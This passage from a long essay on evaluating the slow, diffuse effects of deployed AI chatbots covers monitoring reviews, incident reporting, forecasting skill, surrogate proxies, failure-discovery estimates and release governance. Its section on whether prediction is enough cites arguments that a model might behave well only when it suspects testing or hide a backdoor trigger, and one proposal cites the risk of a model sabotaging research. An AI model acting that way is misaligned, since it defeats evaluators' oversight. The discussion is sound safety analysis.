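These three kinds of study are still unusual. In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a review of how organisations monitor AI systems after release. For this review, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops and 87 papers. They sort monitoring into six categories:

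| Category | Question | One difficulty that the review lists |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Too few reliable answers to check its outputs against |
| Operational | Does the service run consistently? | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is it clear to its users, and are its outputs good? | Little research on how people and AI systems influence each other |
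| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | Models that may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Little tracking of users who break the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people flourish? | No settled measures of benefit to people |

Most diffuse effects belong in the last category, though changes in individual users also come under human factors. The review lists two gaps under large-scale impacts: organisations have no agreed way to measure whether a system is good for people, and their incident logs do not capture large-scale effects. It adds that models people download and run themselves are hard to track because no single company holds the logs.

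Rao and colleagues also limit their subject to the AI system and whatever interacts with it directly. To keep the review manageable, they leave out social indicators and economic trends, where many diffuse effects would appear. A company could follow good practice in all six categories and still never ask whether employers trust letters less than they used to. Workshop participants raised a related problem, the "streetlight effect", which is the habit of searching where data is easy to get. For example, a chatbot company can easily get chat logs but would find it harder to learn about a former user's friendships.

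### Why incident reports miss diffuse harms

Much of the monitoring outside companies relies on incident reports. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, held more than 750 incidents when its editors described their work in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). They define an incident as an alleged event in which an AI system harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. This definition is easier to apply to a car crash than to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The editors could not establish when the algorithm came into use or when the harm ended, and they could have counted the scandal as one incident or as one for each family.

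Paeth and colleagues record harms that are spread over thousands of people and may not be observable in any one of them, but say these cases are perhaps the most difficult to analyse and compare. Somebody also has to notice a harm before anyone can report it, and participants at NIST's workshops complained that the recorded incidents depend heavily on news coverage.

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose collecting reports from ordinary users and looking for patterns. Their model is the American vaccine reporting system, in which patients and doctors report possible side effects and officials investigate when one appears more often than usual. They note that people on social media quickly spotted the flattering version of GPT-4o, but that the flattery affected nearly everyone and made for funny posts. A fault that affected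 only a small group and was dull to post about would attract far less attention.

Pooled reports could reveal some diffuse harms. In one of Dai and colleagues' examples, a bank's software refuses loans to financially healthy Black applicants more often than to others. No applicant can tell from a single refusal that the software is biased, but each can report being refused, and the pattern may show up across many reports.

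This works much less well when people do not notice the outcome, or when it is common anyway. A freelancer who gets no callback learns almost nothing, since most of the 51 applicants for a typical job get none. In the earlier example, an AI system raised the yearly rate of depression among its users from 5 to 5.1 per cent. Of every 51 users who became depressed, 50 would have done so without it. Even if every depressed user filed a report, the system's effect would raise the number of reports by only 2 per cent, and one widely read news story about chatbots and depression could easily change it by more.

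### What the next test can use

Observation can give testers new things to look for. Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions, so a company could apply them to a new model's replies in a deployment simulation. At the rate they found, 200,000 conversations would include about 150 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs, enough to make a doubling of that rate clear. But these conversations mostly grew worse over many exchanges, and a simulation that regenerates only the last reply would not show how the new model would have handled the earlier exchanges.

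Developers can use the same ratings to test the training process before they have a new model to release. They often train chatbots with a preference model, which scores possible replies by how much people would probably like them. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and checked which ones Anthropic's preference model scored highest. Choosing the highest-scoring replies did not make disempowering replies much more or less common. The preference model therefore did little to discourage the behaviour on these prompts, and a developer who wanted less of it would need to change how the preference model scores replies.

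Logs can also show how often users get a certain kind of reply, but measuring its effect still takes a trial, which surveys help to plan. Zhang and colleagues' analysis explained about 58 per cent of the variation in well-being at the second survey, mostly from people's scores a year before. A year-long trial that adjusted for starting scores could therefore need fewer than half as many people at the end. But if it lost participants at the same rate as the survey, it would have to enrol about 2.7 times as many people as it needed at the end, which would cancel the reduction.

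The cover-letter studies suggest what a staged release could measure about effects that arise between people. A platform could launch a writing tool in some job categories but not others, then check whether good letters still led to callbacks in each. The actual change appeared within a month, so such a test need not delay a release for long. However, Freelancer.com could do this because it ran both the market and the tool. OpenAI and Anthropic do not see how employers treat letters written with their chatbots, so they would need data from employers or job sites.

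Measuring a system's effects also requires records from before its release. Cui and colleagues could measure the fall because they had three months of applications from before the launch, whereas Anthropic's researchers could study trends only in the conversations the company had kept. If recording starts late, a harmful product can look harmless. For example, employers who already distrust cover letters have little trust left to lose, so a study that began today might find that a new writing tool had almost no effect on their trust.

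## What would show that a system is understood before release

Nobody can check a company's claim to understand its new AI system until the company divides it into narrower claims that evidence could contradict. Six of these matter most for diffuse effects:

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| We can forecast what will change | Forecasts registered before release come closer than an assumption of no change |
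| We would have seen a harm that matters | A study rules out effects above a stated size |
| Our quick measures predict the slow outcome | Earlier long studies confirm the link |
| We have seen nearly every kind of failure | Few new kinds appear after release |
| Our forecasts hold for other people and uses | They succeed for groups and uses left out of the original tests |
| We know what heavier and wider use will do | Measurements at several levels predict the next one |

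A company could establish all six without knowing how the system works inside. Whether that would be enough is a matter of dispute.

### Forecasts that beat an assumption of no change

A forecast is only useful if it is closer to the truth than the assumption that nothing will change. Forecasters measure this as skill:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of assuming no change)

Suppose flattering replies rise from 100 to 150 in every 100,000, and the company had forecast 140. The forecast was off by 10, and assuming no change would have been off by 50, so the skill is 1 − 10/50, or 0.8. A skill of zero means the forecast was no more accurate than assuming no change, and a negative skill means it was less accurate.

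One good forecast may be luck. If a company forecasts 20 behaviours by a worthless method, each forecast has an even chance of beating the no-change assumption. At least 11 of the 20 would beat it about 41 per cent of the time, but at least 15 would do so only about 2 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the behaviours change independently. If several tend to rise and fall together, 15 successes are weaker evidence that the method works.

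A company can pass this test without understanding much if it forecasts only behaviours that are easy to predict, or makes many forecasts and publishes only the accurate ones. Giving an outsider the full list of forecasts before release would prevent both.

OpenAI's deployment simulation comes closest to meeting the standard, but its forecasts for GPT-5.4 beat the no-change assumption in only 11 of 20 categories and did not beat it on average. Williams and colleagues call predicting a model's behaviour before deployment a natural benchmark for understanding it. By that benchmark, OpenAI partly understood what GPT-5.4 would write. Forecasts about people are rarer and have done worse. In the covert persuasion trial, replayed conversations led the researchers to greatly overestimate how many people would encounter the argument.

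### Null results that rule something out

A company that reports "no evidence of harm" should also say how much harm its study could have missed. Drug researchers choose a margin in advance, the largest harm they would tolerate, and the drug passes if the whole confidence interval lies below that margin. By the formula given earlier, a harmless system has an 80 per cent chance of passing a trial with 15.7 / margin² people per group.

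The right margin depends on how many people will use the system. In the earlier example, a rise in loneliness of 0.03 standard deviations put about 300,000 more people in serious difficulty among 100 million users. Among 10,000 users, the same rise would put about 30 more people in that position, so a company might reasonably accept a looser margin.

Careless work makes an effect harder to find, which in most trials hurts the researchers but here helps a company that hopes to find none. Anything that makes the two groups look more alike makes the system look safer. If 40 per cent of the control group use a similar chatbot anyway, a true harm of 0.045 would be measured as 0.027, and a large enough trial would pass the system against a margin of 0.03. A questionnaire that fails to detect loneliness would also make the system look safer.

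One safeguard is to include something that ought to have an effect and check that the trial detects it. The persuasion trial did this with its single open conversation, which clearly moved opinion, so a questionnaire unable to detect persuasion cannot explain the tiny effect of the covert arguments.

None of the chatbot trials described earlier ruled out an effect as small as 0.03, though the month-long trial of friendly chatbots came fairly close to doing so for wellbeing.

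### Proxy measures that predict the long run

When an outcome takes years to appear, researchers usually measure something quicker. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a criterion for when this is justified. Let W be whether a person got the treatment, S the proxy and Y the long-run outcome. The proxy is valid if

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

A proxy can stand in for an outcome only if the treatment affects the outcome entirely through the proxy. Once you know someone's score on the proxy, learning whether they were treated then doesn't help you predict how they will fare. Extra heartbeats failed this test badly as a proxy, because the heart drugs described earlier suppressed them and still killed people.

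A single proxy seldom captures a whole effect. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several:

1. Researchers run a randomised experiment and measure several short-term outcomes.
2. They find other records that contain both those short-term outcomes and the long-run one. The records need not show who received any treatment.
3. From these records they derive a formula that predicts the long-run outcome from the short-term ones.
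4. They apply the formula to everyone in the experiment.
5. The difference between the average predictions for the treated and untreated groups is the estimated long-run effect.

Suppose tutoring raises maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older records, each extra maths point goes with $100 more in yearly earnings and each reading point with $50. The estimated effect on earnings is 4 × $100 + 2 × $50 = $500 a year.

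The method requires a fair comparison in the experiment, which random assignment provides. It also requires that the proxies together meet Prentice's criterion, and that they predict the outcome the same way in both sets of people, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. Researchers cannot check the last two assumptions from the data they start with, because no single record contains the treatment, the proxies and the outcome.

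Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme whose long-run effect was already known. In the late 1980s, researchers in Riverside, California, randomly assigned about 5,400 people on welfare to the programme or to a control group. Over nine years, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set these results aside and tried to predict them, using a formula derived from 13,725 people in three other parts of California.

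| Data used | Effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 months | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| First year | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| First 18 months | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| First 3 years | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| Actual nine-year effect | 6.4 | |

Treating the effect at 18 months as the lasting one would have given an estimate nearly twice the true effect, while the index's estimate was almost exactly right. But with only three months of data, the index's estimate was far too low.

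Because they had the full results, Athey and colleagues could also test the assumptions. With 18 months of proxies, being in the programme added only 0.4 points to the predicted outcome, which is indistinguishable from zero, so Prentice's criterion appeared to hold. Comparability did not appear to hold, because people in Riverside did about 1.1 points worse than people elsewhere with the same proxy scores, which is more than chance would explain. The error was small enough to leave the estimate nearly right, though nobody could have known that beforehand. If they had not assumed Prentice's criterion, the same data would have been compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

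Technology companies have tested proxies more often than anyone else. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of Netflix data with results after 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 per cent of the time, but most of the changes had no significant effect at either point, which made agreement easy. The 14-day index identified 65 per cent of the changes that the 63-day results would have justified launching. The long-run outcome was also an average over all 63 days, so more than a fifth of it came from the same 14 days used to predict it.

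Experts from 15 online platforms reached a similar view at a workshop described in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). They agreed that short-run and long-run effects usually go in the same direction, but there are exceptions. In one case, for a random group of users, Facebook weakened the rules that demoted clickbait and other low-quality posts. Those users were more active than everyone else after a month but less active after two years.

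A validated proxy can still fail on the next product. One reason is a hidden common cause. People with plenty of free time may use a service heavily this month and still be using it next year, so heavy use predicts loyalty even if making someone use it more would not make them loyal. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this can produce a "surrogate paradox", in which a change raises short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention. The other reason is gaming. One workshop participant gave the example of a team that finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, then sends everyone a notification every seven days. The notifications raise day-7 activity, so it no longer predicts day-60 activity the way it did before.

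Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a company cannot validate a proxy without running at least some long experiments. The platforms have run some, but the long-run outcome they measure is usually continued use or revenue. None of the chatbot trials described earlier lasted long enough to validate a proxy for loneliness or lost skills.

### Few surprises after release

A company can estimate how many failures its tests have not yet found, using a method from I. J. Good and Alan Turing. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) recounts that they worked on the problem while breaking German Enigma ciphers. They used the number of things seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next thing would be new.

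Suppose a type of failure occurs in a share p of conversations. The chance that it never appears in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. Adding up over all types, the expected chance that the next conversation shows an unseen type is

Σ p × (1 − p)^n

The chance that a type appears exactly once is n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1). Adding these up gives the expected number of types seen once, and dividing that by n gives

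Σ p × (1 − p)^(n−1)

The two sums are almost identical, so the number of types seen exactly once, divided by n, estimates the chance that the next conversation shows an unseen type. If testers audit a million conversations and find 12 types of failure exactly once each, that chance is about 12 in a million. A system that handles 100 million conversations a day would then show unseen types in about 1,200 of them. Those failures probably belong to more than one type, because a single type that common would almost certainly have turned up in the test.

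The estimate has a wide margin, since a count of 12 is compatible with a true average of anything from about 6 to 21. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the method's bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so with a million conversations it hardly matters. These assumptions matter more:

- The audited conversations are independent random draws from the same mix that users will produce after release. A new feature that attracts new requests breaks this assumption, as does a trick for misusing the model that spreads from user to user.
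- The auditors notice every failure.
- They sort failures into types consistently. A company could improve its estimate by using broader types, for example by filing insults, mockery and threats together as "rudeness", so that fewer types appear only once.
- The model stays the same.

The estimate also doesn't measure severity, so the unseen failures could be trivial or disastrous. Rare disasters are especially easy to miss. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including it.

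After release, the company can check the estimate. If about 12 of the next million conversations contain new types of failure, the audit was probably sound, but a count of 60 would mean something was wrong with the sample or the auditors. Drug regulators still find many surprises after approval. OpenAI's audit of GPT-5.4 found no surprises, but the company had barely been able to test whether the audit would detect one.

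This is the least helpful of the six tests for diffuse effects, because it counts failures that an auditor can recognise in a conversation. A slow loss of confidence, or of trust in cover letters, may never appear in one.

### Forecasts for new people and new uses

The people in a test rarely match the people who will use the product. If the test included some people from every relevant group, researchers can correct for this by reweighting the results. Suppose a chatbot raises loneliness by 0.01 standard deviations in adults and 0.08 in teenagers. In a trial where 5 per cent of participants are teenagers, the average increase is 0.0135. If 20 per cent of real users are teenagers, researchers can reweight the results to get an average of 0.024. But if the trial included no teenagers, no amount of data from adults will show the effect on teenagers. Chou and colleagues make the same point about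 tasks that an experiment never included.

A fair test is to leave out a group or a use while developing the forecast, then predict its result and compare the prediction with the measured result. Athey and colleagues did this when they predicted Riverside's results from other places. A poor forecast can easily pass if the omitted group closely resembles the rest. Groups can also be left out unintentionally. Sigerson and colleagues note that short experiments over-represent very active users and can miss people who do not visit during the test.

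Proxies developed for one kind of change do not work well for others. The workshop participants generally agreed that a formula learnt from experiments on notifications could mislead a team changing how posts are ranked. Forecasts of what a model writes hold up somewhat better. Williams and colleagues' forecasts were less accurate when based on old public conversations, but were still useful as a rough guide. However, the researchers caution that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do, which is when a company would need it most.

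### Heavier use and wider adoption

Two measurements are only enough to fit a straight line, and many effects don't follow a straight line as use grows. In the earlier example of stories written with AI, diversity rose from 0.600 to 0.607 when a tenth of writers used the tool. Extending that line would give a prediction of 0.67 at full use, but the true figure was 0.40. A company should measure at several levels of use, predict the result at the next level, and check the prediction.

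Kirk and colleagues measured effects at different levels of friendliness and fitted curves that could rise and then fall, so they could see whether the friendliest version had the largest effect. Neither their study nor the other chatbot trials described earlier varied how long people talked.

The length of exposure also matters. Sigerson and colleagues cite an experiment at the music service Pandora in which the effects of changing the number of adverts could more than double between two months and a year.

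There is even less evidence on wider adoption. The French trial of job-search help varied the share of people who received it, but none of the chatbot trials varied the share of users among people who affect one another. The cover-letter studies measured a market-wide effect only after it had happened.

### Whether prediction is enough

Some people think a system that passes tests like these needs no further explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that medical AI should be judged mainly by its results. Doctors already rely on many treatments, such as lithium, without knowing how they work. London argues that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, explaining a result can matter less than being able to produce it and verify its accuracy. Doctors can also be confident in explanations that are wrong, as they were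 with the heart drugs.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard disagree in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (2022). They argue that medical AI benefits patients only through how doctors and patients interpret its output, so a system that people can interpret may do more good than a slightly more accurate one that they cannot. The trial in which people got worse at naming illnesses with a chatbot's help gives some support to this argument, but also to London's, because a test of results revealed the problem.

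Predictions can fail when conditions change, which is the main argument against relying on them. In the 1990s researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model learnt that asthma lowers the risk of death. This was accurate for those patients, because hospitals treated people with both conditions so intensively that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, it would have withdrawn the treatment that made the prediction true. The researchers caught the problem because this model consisted of rules they could read. A more accurate neural network had probably learnt the same pattern, but in a form nobody could read.

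London's side can fairly reply that the researchers tested the wrong claim. They knew how well the model predicted deaths under existing care, but they needed to know what would happen when doctors acted on its predictions. A trial of the model in use would have shown this, though patients might have died. The pneumonia case is therefore a strong argument for testing a model under the conditions of actual use, and for first examining how the model works inside when such a test is dangerous. It does not show that judging models by their results is wrong.

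Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, raises a harder problem in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023). Unlike a pneumonia model, an advanced AI system might try to pass its tests by behaving well whenever it suspected it was being tested. Hubinger argues that success at predicting behaviour in the cases people can test may be weak evidence about the cases they fear, because some of those are impossible to stage. For example, a model could behave well until it saw the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Nobody had factored it when Hubinger was writing, so testers could not have produced the trigger.

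Developers could also predict a model's behaviour without understanding it, by training a second, similar model and watching what it does. Hubinger therefore proposes that evaluators judge whether developers understand what sort of model they have made and why, with stricter demands for more capable models. Hubinger says explicitly that this understanding need not come from reading the model's internal signals. Ordinary tests would still be used. In a follow-up, *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), Hubinger repeats that behavioural tests are probably fine for measuring what a model is able to do. The concern is with using them to measure what it is inclined to do.

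Nobody knows how to carry out this proposal. Hubinger admits that it is unclear how a developer would prove such understanding, and that there may be no example yet of anyone understanding a model well enough to catch the dangerous failures. The useless claim that every part of the model matters for everything it does would pass one method of checking explanations. In a later comment, Hubinger suggests a more modest standard for slower progress that would require companies to explain exactly why each past failure occurred. Even this standard would be demanding, and OpenAI's account of its flattering update might not meet it because it gives the company's best guess at the cause.

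Developers could narrow the gap between the two sides by predicting what will happen when someone alters a model's internal signals in a particular way. This is a tougher test because such predictions are hard to make by studying the model's ordinary replies. Kirk and colleagues adjusted such signals to make a chatbot friendlier, so a simple form of the technique for altering them already exists.

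For diffuse effects, London's position seems stronger. A chatbot can make people slightly lonelier without hiding anything, and much of the mechanism lies in its users and their friends. Good measurements of those people under realistic conditions would reveal the harm even if no one could explain the model. But prediction still requires some knowledge of causes. Prentice's criterion is a claim about how a treatment works, and researchers need some idea of this to judge whether last year's experiment applies to this year's product. If the model might be deceiving its testers, Hubinger's objection still applies, and none of the six tests resolves it.

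### A warmer assistant with a memory

Suppose a company with 100 million users plans to replace its assistant with a warmer one that remembers earlier conversations. The company claims that the change will not increase users' loneliness by more than 0.03 standard deviations over a year. The figures in this example are invented.

The company first replays old conversations through the new model. It then registers a forecast that replies encouraging emotional reliance will rise from 20 to 50 per 100,000. After a release to 1 per cent of users, the true figure is 44. The forecast was off by 6 and the no-change assumption by 24, so the skill is 0.75. The company's forecasts also beat the no-change assumption for 15 of the 20 behaviours it listed, so it can fairly say that it knows what the assistant will write.

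The next step is a three-month trial with 17,400 adults in each group. After adjustment for how lonely people were at the start, those with the new assistant end up lonelier by 0.010, with an interval from −0.005 to 0.025. The whole interval is below 0.03, so the assistant passes, but only for adults and for three months.

The company predicts the effect after a year from two proxies, loneliness at three months and time spent with friends. In older survey data, a difference of 1 in loneliness at three months predicts a difference of 0.6 at a year, and each hour less with friends per week predicts an extra 0.10. In the trial, loneliness rose by 0.010 and time with friends fell by 12 minutes (0.2 hours) a week. The index is therefore 0.6 × 0.010 + 0.10 × 0.2, or 0.026, just inside the margin.

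The company has followed only one earlier trial for a full year. In that trial, the same index predicted an effect of 0.02, but the true effect was 0.05. Some of the effect had bypassed both proxies, so Prentice's criterion did not hold. If the index is wrong by the same amount this time, the new assistant's effect after a year will be 0.056, nearly twice the margin. The result of this test is a fail, and the only sure remedy is a longer trial.

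The audit for unseen failures goes better. Testers found 12 types of failure exactly once in a million simulated conversations, which implied that about 12 of the next million conversations would contain a new type. The first million real conversations contain 15. But the company has passed only for failures that show in a single reply, because the simulations covered only single replies and a memory can cause problems that take weeks to develop.

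The forecast for new groups, that teenagers would respond like adults, then fails. A separate trial, with 4,000 teenagers per group and their parents' consent, finds an effect of 0.08, with an interval from about 0.05 to 0.11. Because teenagers are a tenth of the assistant's users, the three-month effect averaged over all users is still only 0.017. Someone who looked only at that average would pass the assistant and miss the effect on 10 million teenagers.

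Finally, the company randomly assigns adults to different amounts of daily use. The effect is 0.00 at 10 minutes and 0.02 at 30 minutes. A straight line through those points predicts 0.05 at an hour, but the company measures 0.09. It now knows that the harm rises more steeply with longer use, but it has no data on people who talk for three hours a day.

To study wider adoption, the company gives the assistant to every student at 30 colleges and to none at 30 others, then surveys 100 students at each. It finds no difference in loneliness. But students at the same college resemble one another, and if the correlation is 0.05, as in the earlier example about schools, the study would probably have missed any effect smaller than about 0.18. That is six times the margin, so the company still does not know how the assistant affects loneliness when students' friends have it too.

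## Whether release should wait for understanding

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described a "dilemma of control" that applies closely to diffuse effects. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects on society. By the time they can see the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, nobody in 1908 could have anticipated the air pollution and leaded petrol that came with mass car ownership, and now that those effects are easy to see, it is hard to change how people travel.

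More research before release cannot fully reveal a new technology's effects. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, new technologies are still changing, and their effects become evident only as people deploy them widely and build institutions around them. For example, employers on Freelancer.com had no reason to distrust tailored letters until many applicants had the writing tool. Collingridge advised relying less on prediction and keeping technologies easy to change.

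No company has published evidence that its chatbot passes all six tests in the previous section. People disagree about what a company should be allowed to do in the meantime.

### Approval before release

Under the drug model, nobody may sell a product until a regulator is satisfied with the evidence. In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress for a similar system for the most powerful AI models. According to Quartz (2026), the plan would let the government block or delay releases that pose catastrophic risks. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the plan to American aviation rules. It also notes that OpenAI's proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's, would not let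 the evaluator block a release.

The best reason for requiring approval is that a company profits from releasing its model. If its tests are worrying but inconclusive, it will be tempted to go ahead, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. A regulator can treat that doubt as a reason to withhold approval.

But approval is only as reliable as the tests it is based on. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), which drew on interviews with 16 experts, concluded that evaluations alone could not establish whether a model was safe in real use. It ranked licensing as the least workable of three ways regulators could use evaluations, behind exploring risks in general and investigating a particular model. The institute still wanted regulators to be able to block models that appeared unsafe. In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim responds to such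 doubts by arguing that poor evidence is far better than none, as long as somebody has to act on it.

That reply is convincing for hacking, where a few days of testing can reveal a dangerous ability, but less so for slow effects on users. A regulator who wanted to know how a chatbot affects loneliness over a year would have to hold back every new model for more than a year, and would still not know what happens when everybody uses it.

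Delay also has drawbacks. AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that if a company keeps using a model internally while the public waits, the gap between what the company has and what everyone else knows about will grow, leaving society less chance to understand the technology and react to it. It tentatively recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

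### Small, reversible steps

The opposite view is that people should start using AI early because they learn what it does by using it. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) presents a two-period economic model in which the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of people who use the technology, so no harm can be discovered in that period if nobody uses it.

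Suppose full use of a technology brings a benefit of 1 per year, but there is a 25 per cent chance that it is harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4 per year. The expected value of a year's use is 1 − 0.25 × 4 = 0, so without learning whether the technology is harmful, using it is no better or worse than leaving it alone.

If everyone uses the system in the first year, they will find out whether it is harmful. If they can then stop, the second year is worth 1 with a probability of 75 per cent and 0 otherwise, so the expected gain is 0.75. What people learn in the first year therefore justifies using the system early.

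If they cannot stop, a harmful technology causes a loss of 3 in the second year, and the expected gain falls to 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. They then do best by starting with half the population. This gives them only an even chance of discovering a harm, but if they do, only half the people are stuck with it. The expected gain from starting this way is 0.19. Irreversibility therefore favours a smaller first step, but in this case it does not favour waiting for proof.

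Gans also argues that laboratory tests can identify only the direct effects of AI, not those that arise once people and institutions adjust. For example, generative AI might at first make school assessment harder and demotivate pupils, but later give them new ways to learn. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* makes a similar case for small experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage.

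More use makes harms such as crashes and deleted files easier to discover, but this may not hold for diffuse effects. If everyone starts using a chatbot in the same month and loneliness rises slightly, researchers have no non-users to compare them with. They would learn more if the chatbot were released in some regions before others.

Rolling back a release also doesn't undo all of its effects. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, but a company can't restore an employer's trust in cover letters or a skill that someone has lost.

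### When slower adoption pays

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) starts from the possibility that people will be unable to abandon a technology once they have adopted it. In its example, it may be impossible to remove chatbots from secondary education even if it becomes clear that they harm learning.

In their economic model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new one may lead to a "disaster", meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. Some of the sectors that have adopted it then cannot switch back. When the possible damage is large, a sector should adopt only if

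gain from using it now > chance that the disaster arrives now × chance of being stuck × long-run loss if stuck

As time passes without a disaster, people have reason to think that one is less likely, so more sectors should adopt the new technology. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an example in which there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster will ever happen, and an average wait of 20 years if it does. Half of the adopting sectors cannot switch back, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. The best path to full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

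Surprisingly, faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. This result assumes that more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Also, when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses little. If the possible damage is smaller than the benefit, the result reverses and faster improvement justifies faster adoption, though adoption should still be gradual.

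The inputs behind the 40-year figure are guesses, so it shouldn't be treated as a forecast. The disaster probability, for instance, is double the median answer in a survey about existential risk. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn at the same speed however few of them use the technology, which they describe as a simplification. Gans shows that much of the disagreement comes from this assumption, since people would learn nothing by waiting if they learned only from use.

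Both economic models treat the absence of observed harm as evidence of safety, which is a serious problem for diffuse effects. With the numbers above, 20 years without an observed disaster should lower the estimated chance of one from 20 to about 8 per cent. But that assumes people would notice any disaster that happened. If they would notice only one in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 19 per cent.

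A government could act on this without slowing every use of AI. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors with little potential for harm can adopt AI freely and the others must wait. For chatbots, that might mean allowing use in offices early and in schools later, though the same product often serves both.

### Gates before staff use a model

Some people, like Korzekwa, think testing before public release comes too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that such testing makes sense for cars and toys, where the main risk is to the consumer. But a powerful AI model could be stolen before its release, staff could misuse it, or it could pursue unintended goals and sabotage later research. METR therefore wants companies to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, and to forecast those abilities before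 training.

In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies wait a fixed period before using a new leading model for their own AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives the length as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, has committed to a 14-day trial version.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how a legal version could work:

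1. The developer saves a copy of the model during training and sends an auditor its hash, a short code that identifies that exact copy.
2. The developer tests the copy for a minimum number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90.
3. During that time, staff may use it only for safety testing, though they can go on training it.
4. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named copy early for a specific purpose, such as countering a harmful model.

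A company cannot shorten a fixed wait under pressure from a competitor. A hash of the tested model also prevents the company from testing one model and using another. The minimum wait might have to grow, because some problems take longer to appear, such as those involving memory, long tasks or large groups of agents.

Critics mostly object that the proposed waits are too short. Gould and Bostock tested them in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group, and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 126 days and a 14-day wait by about 37. The delay is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier,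 Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

Keeping a model from a company's staff reveals nothing about diffuse effects, such as those on teenagers or job applicants. Anthropic's commitment also covers only research aimed at making future models more capable, so as worded it would allow the company to release a model to the public on the first day of the wait.

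### A register of expected effects

Hill's *Adaptive Trust Infrastructures for AI* proposes an "AI ClinicalTrials.gov", named after the American website where researchers register medical trials. A company would have to register each new AI product or major update and assess its psychological, ethical and social effects before release. The assessment could use small pilots, simulations or longer studies. High-risk systems would also have to meet thresholds set in advance.

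Such a register would make it harder for companies to choose their measure of success after seeing the results. If a company had to write down that its new assistant would not make adults lonelier, how it would measure this and when it would report, outsiders could check its results against that plan. They could also see which companies had never tested for such an effect. Lunde could show how few AI medical devices have been through trials on patient outcomes, in part because a registry of medical trials already existed.

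A company can't register an effect it hasn't thought of, which is Collingridge's dilemma again. It might also fill the form with vague statements that no result could contradict. Hill presents no trial of the idea, and updates every few weeks could produce more entries than anyone would read. Still, a register would take little time, and ecologists were able to test GM crops for slow harm because they had named the harm first. The register seems a useful addition to any of the other approaches but a weak safeguard by itself.

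### Testing and liability

Governments can also make developers pay for harm. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) compares this with compulsory testing. In its economic model, one developer chooses how novel an algorithm to build. A more novel algorithm is more useful, but how much harm it will do is less certain. The harm falls on everyone, including people who never use the algorithm, and increases with the number of users.

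Suppose an algorithm gives its users benefits worth 100 but imposes a loss of 4 on each of 100 people, including the developer. The developer can charge users the full 100 and loses only 4, so it gains 96 by releasing the algorithm, while society as a whole loses 300.

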